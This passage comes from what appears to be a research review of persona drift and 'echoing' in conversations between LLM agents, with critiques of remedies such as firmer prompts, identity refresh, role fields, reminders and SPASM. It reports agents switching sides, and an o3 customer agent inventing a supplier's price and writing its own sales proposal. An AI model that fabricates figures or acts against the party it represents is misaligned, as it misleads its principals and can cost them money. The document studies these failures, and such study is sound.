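| Steering, with no instruction in the conversation | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Instruction restated in every message | 1.27 | 1.34 |
| Instruction restated, plus steering | 1.62 | 1.47 |

An instruction given only once had almost no effect by turn 10, when the theme score was close to the 0.16 of a model with no instruction. Most of the drop came between the first and second turns, when the score fell from 1.44 to 0.64. Strengthening attention to the instruction slowed the decline, but repeating the instruction worked much better. Combining the two raised the theme score further and the overall score by a smaller amount.

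The add-on did much better when it was trained on requests that followed unrelated conversation. Its overall score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns even though the instruction was never restated, which is about as good as restating it every time. This training took three times as much computing.

Strong steering also has a drawback, as in the Harvard experiments. On LFM2.5, a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the strongest setting raised the average score for expressing a persona from 76.5 to 90.4 out of 100 but lowered coherence from 77.1 to 55.1.

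The user's turns in the ten-turn test were fixed requests, so there was no second agent to imitate. Drift was still severe, which fits the Harvard result when the partner had an empty system prompt. It is still unknown whether steering or restatement would work as well with a partner that has a strong voice.

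## The Salesforce customer and seller experiments: firmer prompts, identity refresh and a required role field

The Harvard experiments gave agents personas and habits but no opposing interests. Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce paired customer agents with seller agents, so an agent that changed sides could cost its client money. They tried four remedies for echoing: longer reasoning, firmer prompts, a repeated identity statement and a required role field.

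### Private goals and private tools

In the published hotel prompts, the customer agent has to book a king room for one night for at most $150. It gains a point for every dollar below that limit and loses one for every dollar above it. It also gets five points for Wi-Fi and three each for breakfast and late checkout. The hotel agent gets ten points for completing a booking, five for selling a king bed, one for each extra and a tenth of a point for each dollar of profit. Each agent's system prompt tells it to maximise its own score and keep the scoring rule secret.

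The two agents' interests conflict over price, but some trades benefit both. If the hotel adds breakfast for $2, the customer gains three points and loses two. The hotel gains a point for the extra and a fifth of a point for the money, less a little for the cost of the food. A good negotiator on either side should therefore look for such trades as well as hold firm on price.

The hotel agent has tools to look up rooms and prices and make the booking, while the customer agent has tools to evaluate and save offers. Either agent can end the conversation.

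The other commercial settings are a car sale and a purchase of industrial supplies. The fourth is a medical consultation, where a patient and a doctor exchange information and nothing is sold.

Shekkizhar and colleagues were mainly interested in the customer. They tested 22 customer versions, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, against three sellers that ran on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. They ran more than 2,500 conversations across the 66 pairings, or about 38 per pairing. These were spread over several settings and three versions of the prompt, so the averages are more reliable than the figure for any one combination. All the models are now more than a year old, and current ones may behave differently.

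### A customer agent that speaks for the hotel

In one hotel conversation, Gemini-2.5-Pro plays the customer and GPT-5 plays the hotel. The hotel agent offers a king room with breakfast and late checkout for $145, or $140 if the customer confirms at once. The customer agent takes the $140 offer and gives the guest's name, John Smith. The hotel agent confirms the reservation with "You're all set, Mr. Smith!"

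The customer agent only has to say thank you, but it writes "You are all set, Mr. Smith!", repeats the reservation details and adds "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" It ends by asking whether it can help with anything else.

This is a clear case of echoing, but it didn't harm the customer because the hotel had already made the booking. If the budget was $150, as in the published prompt, the customer agent scored 21 points on the deal: ten for the price, five for Wi-Fi and six for breakfast and late checkout.

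A more serious failure occurred in a conversation about industrial supplies. The supplier's agent says it has no details of the batteries the customer wants and offers general guidance. The customer's agent, running on o3 at its highest reasoning setting, is supposed to get a price from a supplier. Instead, it makes one up and writes its own formal sales proposal, offering 100,000 cells at $3.20 each, or $320,000 in total, with delivery in 25 days.

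The echoing rate doesn't measure the quality of deals, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that customers got bad ones. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that deal values varied widely between runs of the same pairing, but they didn't compare the deals in conversations with and without echoing.

### How often agents echoed

The echoing rates cover only the conversations that ended in a deal, about 93% of the total, and ranged from about 5% to 70% depending on the model. The table gives the rates for customers in the three commercial settings, and the last column shows which models Shekkizhar and colleagues later tested with a required role field.

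| Customer's model | Echoing rate | Tested with a role field |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2–10%, depending on the setting | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13%, depending on the setting | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 | About 10% | No |
| GPT-4o | 17% for supplies, 25% for hotels, 58% for cars | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Varied by about 43 points between settings | Yes |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Varied by about 43 points between settings | No |
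| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64–73%, depending on the setting | No |

Most models echoed least when buying supplies. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest this is because both agents there represent businesses, which is closer to the work developers train models for.

Echoing was also rarer in the medical consultation. GPT-5 echoed in 2% of these conversations, the Gemini models in 15–18% and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in 30%. The other models never echoed. In one case, a patient agent interpreted its own blood sugar readings and told the doctor "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd like". Shekkizhar and colleagues think the doctor's clear authority may keep the roles apart. Llama doesn't fit this explanation, since it echoed about three times as often with a doctor as with a seller.

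Customers accounted for most of the echoing in all three commercial settings. The role itself seems to matter, not just the model, because GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro were among the sellers and both echoed often as customers. Other parts of the design may have widened the gap. The hotel agent's instructions name its employer, while the customer agent's are vaguer. The judge's prompt for hotel conversations also gives detailed examples of customers talking like hotel staff but none of the reverse, so the judge may have been more likely to detect echoing by customers.

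Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. Shekkizhar and colleagues take this as a hint that attention to the instructions fades, as in the Harvard experiments. But conversations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns on average, so echoing typically began about two turns before the end, when the agents were settling the deal. A seller's closing lines are highly formulaic, and the customer agent has often just received some that it can copy, as in Mr. Smith's case.

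The stage of the deal could therefore explain the timing just as well as the length of the conversation. To separate the two, an experimenter could have the agents discuss the city's sights for ten turns before they bargain. If length is the cause, echoing should then start early in the bargaining. The fading explanation already fits GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 poorly, because they rarely echoed, and when they did, they started around turn 3 or 4.

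### Longer reasoning

Reasoning reduced echoing only slightly, from 37.7% of conversations to 32.8%, although writing out intermediate steps before answering should give a model a chance to correct itself before it speaks for the wrong side. The rate was nearly the same at the low (32.7%), medium (32.8%) and high (32.9%) reasoning settings.

These averages combine very different models. GPT-5 and the Gemini models all reason, but GPT-5 rarely echoed while the Gemini models often did. The figures are good evidence that turning up the reasoning setting doesn't prevent echoing, but they are little help in predicting how a particular reasoning model will behave.

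The models' written reasoning suggests why additional reasoning didn't help. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that it covered prices, scores and next steps but rarely included checks such as whether a sentence sounded like the seller's, and more reasoning about the deal can't correct a mistake about whose side the agent is on. The researchers also warn that the written steps often looked like justifications for a reply the model would have given anyway, so they may not reveal what caused it.

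### Three levels of role prompt

Shekkizhar and colleagues wrote three versions of the sentence that tells an agent who it is. For the hotel customer, the minimal version is "You are a customer agent." The behavioural version adds that the agent is booking a hotel room and should act as someone who needs a place to stay and wants good value. In the identity boundary version, the agent represents only the customer's interests and is not responsible for the hotel's success, revenue or occupancy.

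The firmer prompts modestly reduced echoing in some models, but results for the OpenAI models were uneven. Gemini-2.5-Flash's echoing rate stayed between 64% and 73% with all three prompts. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that better prompts can reduce echoing but probably can't eliminate it.

This conclusion is plausible, but the prompts were a weak test of it. The paper describes the strongest version as telling agents not to adopt their partner's role or language, but the published hotel prompt only specifies whose interests the agent serves. An agent could follow that prompt by getting its guest an excellent price, as Mr. Smith's did, and still welcome him to the hotel. CAMEL's "Never flip roles!" is more direct, though agents broke that rule too.

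The customer's instructions are also confusing. "Customer agent" can easily be read as "customer service agent", which is a job on the seller's side. The rest of the prompt, which is the same at all three levels, gives the agent "flexibility in pricing and room assignments" and a commission, both of which would suit a hotel employee better than a guest. The strongest version says that the agent is booking a room "for yourself", but the instructions below it still say that the booking is for a human client.

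This wording can't fully explain the echoing, because GPT-5 rarely echoed with the same prompts, but it may still have misled other models. In one reasoning trace, Gemini-2.5-Pro, playing the customer, planned to pass the booking details "back to the user to keep things flowing". It could write only to the hotel agent, whose messages arrive in the user slot. The model seems to have treated the hotel agent as its client, and a customer agent that does this will naturally report that "your booking is confirmed". Calling the customer agent a buyer in the prompt, and explaining that the messages in the user slot come from the hotel's salesperson, would remove much of the ambiguity.

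### Why identity refresh failed

The next remedy was a reminder, which Shekkizhar and colleagues call identity refresh. Every few turns, the software finds the agent's latest message in its conversation history and adds to the end of it the heading "Internal reassertion of my identity instruction", followed by the identity sentence from the system prompt. The aim was to put the role near the end of the history, where it might have more influence on the next reply.

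The agents began to write the reminder themselves. In one conversation, a customer agent tells the hotel agent "I've saved your booking details", says the hotel agent is all set for its stay and offers further help. The message ends with the internal heading and the sentence "You are a customer agent." The software passes on everything in the finished message, so the hotel agent receives these too.

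The reminder's placement explains this well. The software had put it inside a message labelled as the agent's own. In the model's input, the agent's messages therefore ended with a heading and an identity statement, and the model continued the pattern.

The refresh may also have reinforced the wrong behaviour. If the customer agent has already written "Your reservation is confirmed" and the software adds "You are a customer agent" directly below, the history contains an example of a customer agent speaking for the hotel. Shekkizhar and colleagues report that the visible reminders often increased role confusion, though they give no rates.

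This failure is evidence against altering an agent's past messages, not against reminders in general. Li and colleagues found that repeating the system prompt where the partner never saw it helped. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* also tests another way of delivering reminders, using simulated students. The wording of the reminder matters too, and "You are a customer agent" omits the fact that the agent is buying something.

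### A required role field

The most successful remedy also made agents state their role, but before each message instead of after it. Shekkizhar and colleagues required every reply to have a "role" field, which briefly describes the agent's identity, and a "message" field, which holds the reply itself. A customer agent might fill in "customer booking a room for a guest" and then "Could you include breakfast at $140?" The software sends only the message to the partner.

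The order of the fields matters because each token a model writes depends on the text before it. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide to fixed formats for its models, states that the fields appear in the order in which the developer lists them. If h is everything the agent has received so far, r its role description and m its message, the probability of the whole reply is

P(r, m | h) = P(r | h) × P(m | h, r).

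The model therefore describes its role and then writes a message that follows from the description. If the fields were reversed, the model would finish the message before stating its role, and the description could only affect later turns.

The method depends on the agent describing its role correctly. Shekkizhar and colleagues let agents write anything in the role field, so one that had already drifted could write "hotel booking assistant" and then produce a matching message. OpenAI lets developers restrict a field to a list of allowed values. Allowing only "customer buying a room" would ensure the description was correct, but the agent could still ignore it, just as agents ignore their system prompts.

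### What the 9% shows

With the role field, echoing fell to about 9% across 24 configurations with GPT and Claude Sonnet models in the three commercial settings. The paper's abstract gives this figure alongside rates of up to 70%, but the two figures cover different sets of models. The 70% rate came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, and the 9% figure excludes both Gemini models.

The fair baseline is the same models' earlier rates. GPT-4o averaged about 33% over the three settings, while GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 were mostly at or below 10%. Sonnet 4's highest and lowest rates were 43 points apart, so it averaged at least 14%. The combined baseline was probably between 15% and 25%, depending on Sonnet 4's exact rates and how many versions of each model the 24 configurations include.

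A fall from that range to 9% means the role field removed roughly 40–65% of the echoing, whereas a comparison with 70% would give a reduction of 87%. The smaller effect is still substantial for such a simple change, and it looks larger and more consistent than that of the firmer prompts. Most of it must have come from GPT-4o and Sonnet 4, because GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 had little echoing left to remove. A developer using a model like GPT-5 should therefore expect a small gain.

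Gemini was absent because its 2.5 models could not use tools and a fixed output format in the same request. Anirban_Majumder raised this limitation on Google's developer forum in *Function calling with a response mime type*, and another user in that discussion found that the same request worked with a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. However, one developer's sales bot began calling tools at random when it also had to follow a fixed format. Google's *Using Tools with Gemini API* lists fixed formats combined with Google's built-in tools as a preview feature of the Gemini 3 series. Researchers may therefore be able to test the role field on newer Gemini models, but it's still unknown whether the field would have helped Gemini-2.5-Flash, the model that needed it most.

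Shekkizhar and colleagues report only the echoing rate for the role field. The field may have improved the agents' wording without getting customers better prices. If most echoing starts once the deal is nearly settled, preventing it may not change the price much.

### Is training the cause?

Shekkizhar and colleagues attribute echoing to the fact that models mostly learn the seller's part in training and then have to play the customer. The researchers therefore expect prompts and message formats to reduce echoing but not eliminate it.

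Salesforce's *The A2A Semantic Layer*, a company article about the research, emphasizes agreeableness more. In it, Adam Earle, one of the researchers, says models are so accommodating that two of them can get stuck in a loop of agreement. In the article's example, a shopper's agent tries to return a pair of shoes, accepts a 15% restocking fee and then tells the shop it should charge more. Salesforce plans to add structured message formats to its own agent products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that free-form conversation between agents is unreliable.

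Agreeableness explains the shoe example well. But a habit of playing the service provider better explains why a customer agent would write a supplier's proposal or welcome a guest to a hotel, since neither involves agreeing with anyone.

Some of the data fit that habit. Customers echoed more than sellers, and most models echoed least when the customer represented a business. The habit also fits the results of a separate study, *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), which found that assistant models simulate human users poorly and that better assistants make worse simulators.

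Other results show that the mismatch can't be the whole explanation. Developers trained all of these models mainly as assistants, yet GPT-5 echoed in at most 10% of deals, Llama 3.1 in about 10% and Gemini-2.5-Flash in around 70%. GPT-5 is a better assistant than GPT-4o but echoed far less. The finding of Naous and colleagues might suggest the opposite, although imitating a user realistically is not the same as staying on the customer's side. With the same training, GPT-4o echoed more than three times as often in deals for cars as in deals for supplies. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 both echoed as customers but never as patients, even though patients are no more like assistants than customers are.

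Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that echoing comes from training, largely because longer reasoning and firmer prompts did not eliminate it. But the prompts were ambiguous, and the role field worked fairly well without any retraining. Luo and Laban, who use the same definition of echoing, eliminated it in their own conversations by changing how the software stores the history.

A direct test of the training explanation would change a model's training, which none of the Salesforce experiments did. Naous and colleagues have already trained models to write the user's side of conversations instead of the assistant's. If such a model played the hotel customer with the same tools and prompts and rarely echoed, that would be much stronger evidence for the explanation.

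## Simulated students and long coding sessions: when to remind and what to say

Identity refresh failed in the Salesforce experiments, but there are other ways to remind an agent who it is. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues compared five others, varying the timing and content of the reminders, in 1,200 conversations between a simulated student and a friend.

### Students whose symptoms fade

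The simulated student has ADHD and is played by GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Qwen 3.6 35B. Its system prompt describes someone who loses focus, puts off demanding work, interrupts people and finds it hard to sit still. Half of the students have these symptoms "often" and the other half "sometimes". The student talks with a friend, always played by DeepSeek, who asks short questions about lectures, group work and homework and tells no stories of its own. The student and the friend each write 14 messages.

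To measure drift, Leins and colleagues used an observer's questionnaire that lists 18 symptoms of ADHD in adults. After every four messages, the same four models that played the students rated each symptom from 0 (never or rarely) to 3 (very often), for a total between 0 and 54. As judges, the models saw only the latest four messages, not the persona. The software averaged their ratings.

The researchers tested three kinds of content:

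- The short reminder is two fixed sentences that tell the student to remember its persona and let it show.
- Re-injection repeats the complete persona text.
- The targeted instruction is two to four new sentences by a separate monitor model. The monitor receives the persona, the last four messages, and each symptom's first and current ratings. It then tells the student which behaviour to show more or less of.

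On the fixed schedule, the software sent a reminder after turns 8, 16 and 24. On the triggered schedule, it checked the score after turns 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, and sent a reminder if the score had moved about 4.3 points or more from its first value. Leins and colleagues tested the targeted instruction only with the triggered schedule.

Every reminder was a message beginning with "System:" in the user slot. The software added it to the student's context for one reply and then removed it, so the friend never saw it and it didn't stay in the student's history.

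| Reminder | Timing | Score after turn 4 | Score after turn 28 | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | Triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Re-injection | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Re-injection | Triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Targeted instruction | Triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The percentages are based on how fast the scores fell after turn 8, when the reminders could start to work. From then on, the score fell by 2.39 points every four turns without reminders and by 0.32 with targeted instructions. The benefit is smaller over the whole conversation, in which the score fell by 19.9 points without reminders and by 7.7 with targeted instructions, or 61% less.

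The fitted rates imply that about 8 of those 19.9 points disappeared between turns 4 and 8 without reminders, and about 6 of the 7.7 points disappeared in the same turns with targeted instructions. An earlier first reminder might therefore help more than additional later ones, but no condition included an earlier reminder. Some of the early drop may also be harmless, because a student who opens by describing a terrible day mentions many symptoms at once, and the friend's follow-up questions then take up one thing at a time.

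### A reminder works for about one reply

On the fixed schedule, when a reminder came between two ratings, the average score fell by only 0.55 points with the short reminder and rose by 0.82 with re-injection. When no reminder came, it fell by about 5 points in both conditions. The 5-point fall includes the steep early drop, so it exaggerates the contrast. Still, the effect of a reminder clearly wore off quickly, which is unsurprising because the software removed each one after one reply.

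The trigger had no clear overall advantage over the fixed schedule. It did better at turns 16 and 24, the two later ratings that did not closely follow a fixed reminder. The improvement there probably came from having a recent reminder, regardless of what prompted it. When Leins and colleagues ran extra conversations with five fixed reminders instead of three, scores at turn 24 were 3.4 to 4.6 points higher, though the total decline over the conversation shrank only slightly.

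The trigger also sent more reminders than the fixed schedule, typically five short reminders or four re-injections instead of three. The average score had already fallen by more than the threshold at turn 8, so the trigger often fired at the first opportunity. A higher threshold would lead to fewer reminders but let the student drift further before the first reminder. Checking the score also takes a lot of judging, with 24 questionnaires for a student who writes 14 messages.

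A trigger makes more sense when a program can recognise the fault exactly, which is rarely possible with personas. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes software that warns an agent after it has made the same tool call with the same arguments three times. If the agent does it again, the software pauses and asks the user whether to continue, because a model can ignore a warning.

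### What the reminder should contain

On average, re-injection did better than the short reminder by 0.28 points every four turns. The difference was less certain within each group of students, but of the two, only re-injection had a statistically clear effect on students with moderate symptoms. With a short reminder, the model must still find the persona in its system prompt and apply it, which may be harder when the traits are subtle.

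The 87% for targeted instructions is far higher, but the monitor built those instructions from the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored. Suppose the average rating for interrupting people falls from 2 to 0.5. The monitor detects the drop and tells the student to interrupt more, the student does, and the same judges rate that symptom again. The score would rise even if the student became a caricature who interrupts in every message. Leins and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but didn't measure whether the conversations sounded natural.

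A fairer test would show the monitor nine of the symptoms and score the student on the other nine, or ask human readers whether the student still seemed to be the same person. The target also came from the student's own first ratings, not from the persona text, so if the student played its persona badly in the first four messages, the monitor would help it continue to do so.

The result is still plausible, because a persona has many traits and a model may need help choosing the one that fits the moment. A simple instruction needs less explanation. When Robinette and colleagues had a program repeat the instruction and also explain each lapse, Gemma 2 27B complied in 77.0% of final replies, about as often as with repetition alone.

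Also adding a corrected version of the faulty reply lowered compliance to 73.5%. With the smaller Gemma 7B, compliance fell to 53.7%, below the 56.7% with no remedy. Many of the instructions banned certain words, and the correction showed the model those words again. A reminder that quotes the partner's phrases in order to forbid them might backfire in the same way, so it seems safer to describe the behaviour the agent should show.

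### Does drift level off by itself?

The students' scores were still falling at turn 28. By contrast, *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) argues that drift settles at a stable level and that reminders lower it. If so, a developer wouldn't need ever more reminders as a conversation gets longer.

They gave a test model and GPT-4.1 the same conversation at every turn and compared their predictions for the next tokens, with GPT-4.1 as the standard for keeping to the goal. If q(y) is the test model's probability for token y and p(y) is GPT-4.1's, the divergence is

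D = Σ q(y) ln(q(y) / p(y)).

D is 0 when the predictions are identical. If the test model gives "yes" and "no" 50% each, while GPT-4.1 gives them 90% and 10%, D is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. D measures difference from GPT-4.1, so a model with a different style can have a high D from the first turn onward without drifting.

In one experiment, three open-weight models played customers of a shop or an airline, with goals such as exchanging a keyboard. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 restated the customer's goal and lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%. A model judge rated how well the customer kept to its profile and goal, and the average ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. This is fairly direct evidence that goal reminders help a model play a customer, though the models date from 2024.

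In the other experiment, the models rewrote a passage for eight turns as three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while the user asked for an increasingly informal style. Reminders of the original rules came at turns 3 and 6. Dongre and colleagues estimate that they lowered the stable level of divergence for LLaMA-3.1-8B from 20.4 to 17.6. (The paper doesn't say which experiment these estimates come from, but divergence in the customer conversations averaged only about 6, so they fit the rewriting task.)

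### Testing the equilibrium model

The theory behind these estimates describes how divergence changes from one turn to the next:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ.

Here g is the systematic change, η is random noise no larger than ε, and δ is the reduction from a reminder. The stable level D* is the one at which the expected change is zero. Dongre and colleagues derive a limit on how far divergence can be from it:

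|Dₜ − D*| ≤ λᵗ |D₀ − D*| + (ε − δ̄) / (1 − λ),

where λ is between 0 and 1 and δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders. The first term on the right shrinks towards zero as the conversation goes on. If the reminders are stronger than the noise, the second term is negative. With λ = 0.5, ε = 1 and δ̄ = 2, it is −2, so the distance between divergence and its stable level would eventually have to be −2 or less. No distance can be negative, so the inequality fails in exactly the case that Dongre and colleagues use to explain why reminders work.

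The error comes from measuring the distance to the old stable level after the reminders have moved it. Suppose that divergence returns to D* by a fixed fraction 1 − λ each turn, and that every turn has a reminder of strength δ. Setting the expected change to zero gives a new level of

D* − δ / (1 − λ),

which is 4 points lower in the example. The idea that reminders lower the level therefore survives, but it follows from the assumptions about g and δ, and it needs evidence of its own.

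For that evidence, Dongre and colleagues fit a straight line to the changes:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ.

They take a negative slope b as a sign of a force that pulls divergence back, and −a/b as the stable level. But random noise around a constant also produces a negative slope. Someone who has just rolled a six will usually roll lower next time, although nothing pulls the die back. If each Dₜ is a constant c plus independent noise, the expected change is −(Dₜ − c), so the slope is −1, and the line explains half the variance in the changes.

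The published values are very close to this. Without reminders, the slope is −0.96 for GPT-4.1 and −1.05 for LLaMA-3.1-70B, and the line explains 49% of the variance for both. These results are consistent with a divergence that fluctuates around a constant level rather than building up over eight turns, but they don't show that anything holds it at that level.

Another problem with the estimate of 17.6 is that the slope for LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders is −2.44. With that slope, a divergence 1 point above 17.6 would be followed by one 1.44 points below it, then one about 2.1 points above it, and the swings would keep widening instead of settling at 17.6. Eight turns provide only seven changes to fit, so the slope may be a poor estimate. For LLaMA-3.1-70B, the estimated equilibrium rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. The customers' better ratings are therefore much stronger evidence for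 reminders than the equilibrium estimates are.

Leins and colleagues offer an untested explanation for why their students kept drifting when the customers did not. An airline's agent keeps asking about the booking, which reminds the customer of its goal, while the friend never mentions the student's persona. The two studies also measure such different things that both results could be true.

### A 78-token anchor in coding sessions

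Work with a coding agent can last far longer than either of these experiments. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI from 29 donors. The longest session had 2,484 user turns. The persona to maintain in these sessions is the model's trained default, a cautious assistant that says it has no personal preferences.

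Like Li and colleagues at Harvard, they copied the conversation at various points and asked each copy probe questions, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A judge scored each answer from 0 (a plain personal opinion, such as choosing Python) to 3 (a typical assistant's disclaimer). As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of equal length. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

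In a test of 23 models on one session of 1,242 user turns, 17 had a gap of at least 0.3 points between their scores after filler and after the real session. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the session. Newer models also differ widely. In tests from September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost zero for GPT-6. The session came from a Claude model, so for other companies' models the gap partly reflects how readily they adopt another model's manner.

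The change often came early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step by the agent, and Sonnet 4.6 reached the same gap by step 25. Excerpts from unrelated sessions had about the same effect as the real history. The models seem to pick up a manner of speaking from the kind of text in their context. A slow fading of the system prompt's influence explains these results poorly.

Lu and colleagues had found that a model's activations stayed close to the default assistant's during coding conversations. Both findings can be right, because activations and wording don't always change together. When Ding and colleagues shifted the activations of Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant end of the axis, its answers did not become more assistant-like.

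Their remedy, called an anchor, is an exchange of about 78 tokens that the software inserts once before the probe. In the first pair of messages, the user tells the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and the scripted reply is "Understood." The second pair gives an example of a reply that contains only a single command. The anchor raised the scores of nearly all the models to almost 3.

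This remedy has the same weakness as the targeted instructions for students. The model reads in the anchor that it has no preferences and is then asked for one in the probe. To find out how much the anchor's content mattered, Ding and colleagues replaced it with unrelated exchanges of the same form and tested them on Claude Sonnet 5 in ten sessions.

| Inserted text | Average score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
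| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Exchange about headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Exchange about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Exchange about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| Anchor's instructions at the start and again before the probe, without the demonstration | 2.99 |

The exchange about numbered lists achieved 45% of the anchor's gain without mentioning identity. Apparently, any short, disciplined exchange interrupts the session's style, and the statement about identity adds the rest of the gain. The identity text made hardly any difference to how well the model kept to an output format. On four strict formats that the anchor doesn't demonstrate, Sonnet 5 complied in 82.1% of cases with no inserted text, 90.2% with the anchor and 89.4% with the exchange about unit conversions.

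Restating the session's original goal had little lasting effect on the probe scores, although goal reminders had helped the simulated customers in Dongre and colleagues' experiment. The results differ because that experiment tested whether a model kept to its goal, whereas the probes tested how it talked about itself. A developer who wants to preserve a voice should therefore describe both the voice and the job in the reminder.

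The anchor's effect also lasted much longer than that of the students' reminders, and was still strong on the probe scores 100 messages later. An obvious reason is that the anchor stays in the history, while the software deleted each reminder after one reply. But a direct question about preferences may also lead the model to draw on the anchor's text again, as symptom questionnaires do with personas. No experiment has compared temporary and permanent reminders on the same measure.

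### Compaction is not a reset

When a coding session outgrows the context window, the software compacts it, usually by replacing older messages with a summary. Ding and colleagues compared probe scores before and after 169 compactions and found no clear evidence that compaction restores the original persona, even though it removes much of the text that the model could imitate. The gap changed by an average of −0.03 points, with an uncertainty range of −0.07 to +0.02.

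These tests used Sonnet 5, whose average gap was only 0.165 points, so they rule out a full reset but not a reduction of up to about 45%. The gap is also uncertain, because five judges from different model families disagreed about whether Sonnet 5 had drifted at all. In the session with the larger gaps, compaction increased the gap in four Claude models about as often as it reduced it, which supports the same conclusion.

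A summary can help if the instruction is repeated after it. When Robinette and colleagues had a model summarise the conversation after each lapse and then restated the instruction, Gemma 2 27B complied in 79.4% of final replies. Repetition alone did only about two percentage points worse, so it probably accounts for most of the benefit. A developer who relies on compaction should insert the role or persona text again after each summary.

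The history that changes a model's manner also contains the file names and error messages it needs for the job, so deleting all of it would hurt the work. Ding and colleagues had three models continue the coding work after either the real session or an equally long excerpt from an unrelated one. In cases where both histories led to a usable tool call, the details of the call were more accurate with the real history.

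### Why these reminders worked where identity refresh did not

No experiment has directly compared identity refresh with the other reminders, so any explanation is an inference. The most likely one is where the reminder appeared. Identity refresh put it in the agent's own messages, which the agent then imitated. Leins and colleagues put theirs in the user's messages, so it did not serve as an example of the student's own style.

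The anchor includes scripted replies in the agent's name, and these caused no reported problems. Placing text in the agent's slot may therefore be harmless as long as it forms a separate and sensible reply. In four Claude models, the anchor worked slightly better than a similar statement in the system prompt, by 0.15 to 0.43 points, but the anchor also included a demonstration, which could account for the difference.

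What the reminders said probably mattered too. "You are a customer agent" gives a model little to act on, whereas the full persona lists how the student behaves. Lateness, which Shekkizhar and colleagues list among the reasons for the failure, is a weaker explanation because the triggered reminders also came after the student had begun to drift and still slowed the decline.

It is uncertain whether such reminders would stop a customer agent from talking like the hotel agent, because none of the three studies measured two agents becoming alike. Leins and colleagues scored only the student, which might have lost its symptoms by picking up the friend's manner or by returning to the model's default. Dongre and colleagues measured the distance from GPT-4.1, and the coding sessions were between an agent and a person. An experimenter could test this in the Salesforce hotel negotiations by sending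 the customer agent its full role before each reply, in a temporary message that the hotel agent never sees, and having the same judge count the echoing.

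## SPASM: storing the conversation from each agent's own point of view

Luo and Laban's SPASM changes only the labels that tell an agent who wrote each message, whereas reminders add text to what the agent reads.

SPASM generates artificial dialogues between a client, who has a persona and a problem, and a responder who discusses the problem with them. A program draws the client's age, occupation, city, problem, mood and manner at random. One model rejects implausible combinations, such as an 18-year-old student planning a retirement pension, and another turns each remaining one into a description that begins "You are". The two agents then exchange messages of one to three sentences until another model detects that the client has finished the conversation, or until each agent has written 25 messages. Luo and Laban generated 45,000 conversations from 4,500 personas with SPASM.

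### One history, two views

The software stores the conversation once, as a list of pairs (s₁, c₁), …, (sₜ, cₜ), where s is the speaker and c is the text. Nothing in this list says "user" or "assistant". Before agent i writes, the software replaces each speaker's name with a label relative to that agent:

φᵢ(s) = SELF if s = i, and PARTNER otherwise.

Luo and Laban call this egocentric context projection. It keeps the wording and order of the messages. The table shows an invented four-message history, with labels that follow Luo and Laban's diagram.

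| Stored speaker | Text | Responder's view | Client's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responder | "What's on your mind?" | SELF | PARTNER |
| Client | "My savings. I don't know where to start." | PARTNER | SELF |
| Responder | "How much can you put aside each month?" | SELF | PARTNER |
| Client | "About $200, if nothing breaks." | PARTNER | SELF |

The responder writes next, and the software stores the reply under the responder's name. If the software then sends SELF lines as assistant messages and PARTNER lines as user messages, it produces the same two lists that any correct two-agent program keeps. The single record is mainly a convenience, because a programmer has only one history to maintain and the two lists can't become inconsistent.

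The method extends to larger groups by giving each partner a separate label. If an airline's agent joined the hotel negotiation, the customer agent would see the labels SELF, PARTNER(hotel) and PARTNER(airline). Luo and Laban also allow a single label, OTHER, for everyone else, but then the customer agent could lose track of which company had offered a refund. They tested only two-agent conversations.

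Relabelling can't undo a slip. If the client has already advised the responder to draw up a budget, the client's view correctly labels that advice SELF, which gives the model an example of the client giving advice. Robinette and colleagues found that a model's earlier lapses strongly affect its next reply, so the projection has to work mostly by preventing the first lapse.

### The ablation

To test the projection, Luo and Laban compared it with a baseline they call CONCAT, which gives the client a shared history with conventional speaker labels. They kept the personas, prompts and models the same. To measure persona drift, they used 50 personas with three conversations each, up to 20 messages long. They paired each of three models with a copy of itself. The table shows how much the projection lowered drift in the client's answers to the three probe questions, on the 0-to-2 scale described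 earlier.

| Model | Values | Coping with stress | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.036 | 0.031 | 0.006 (not significant) |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.008 |

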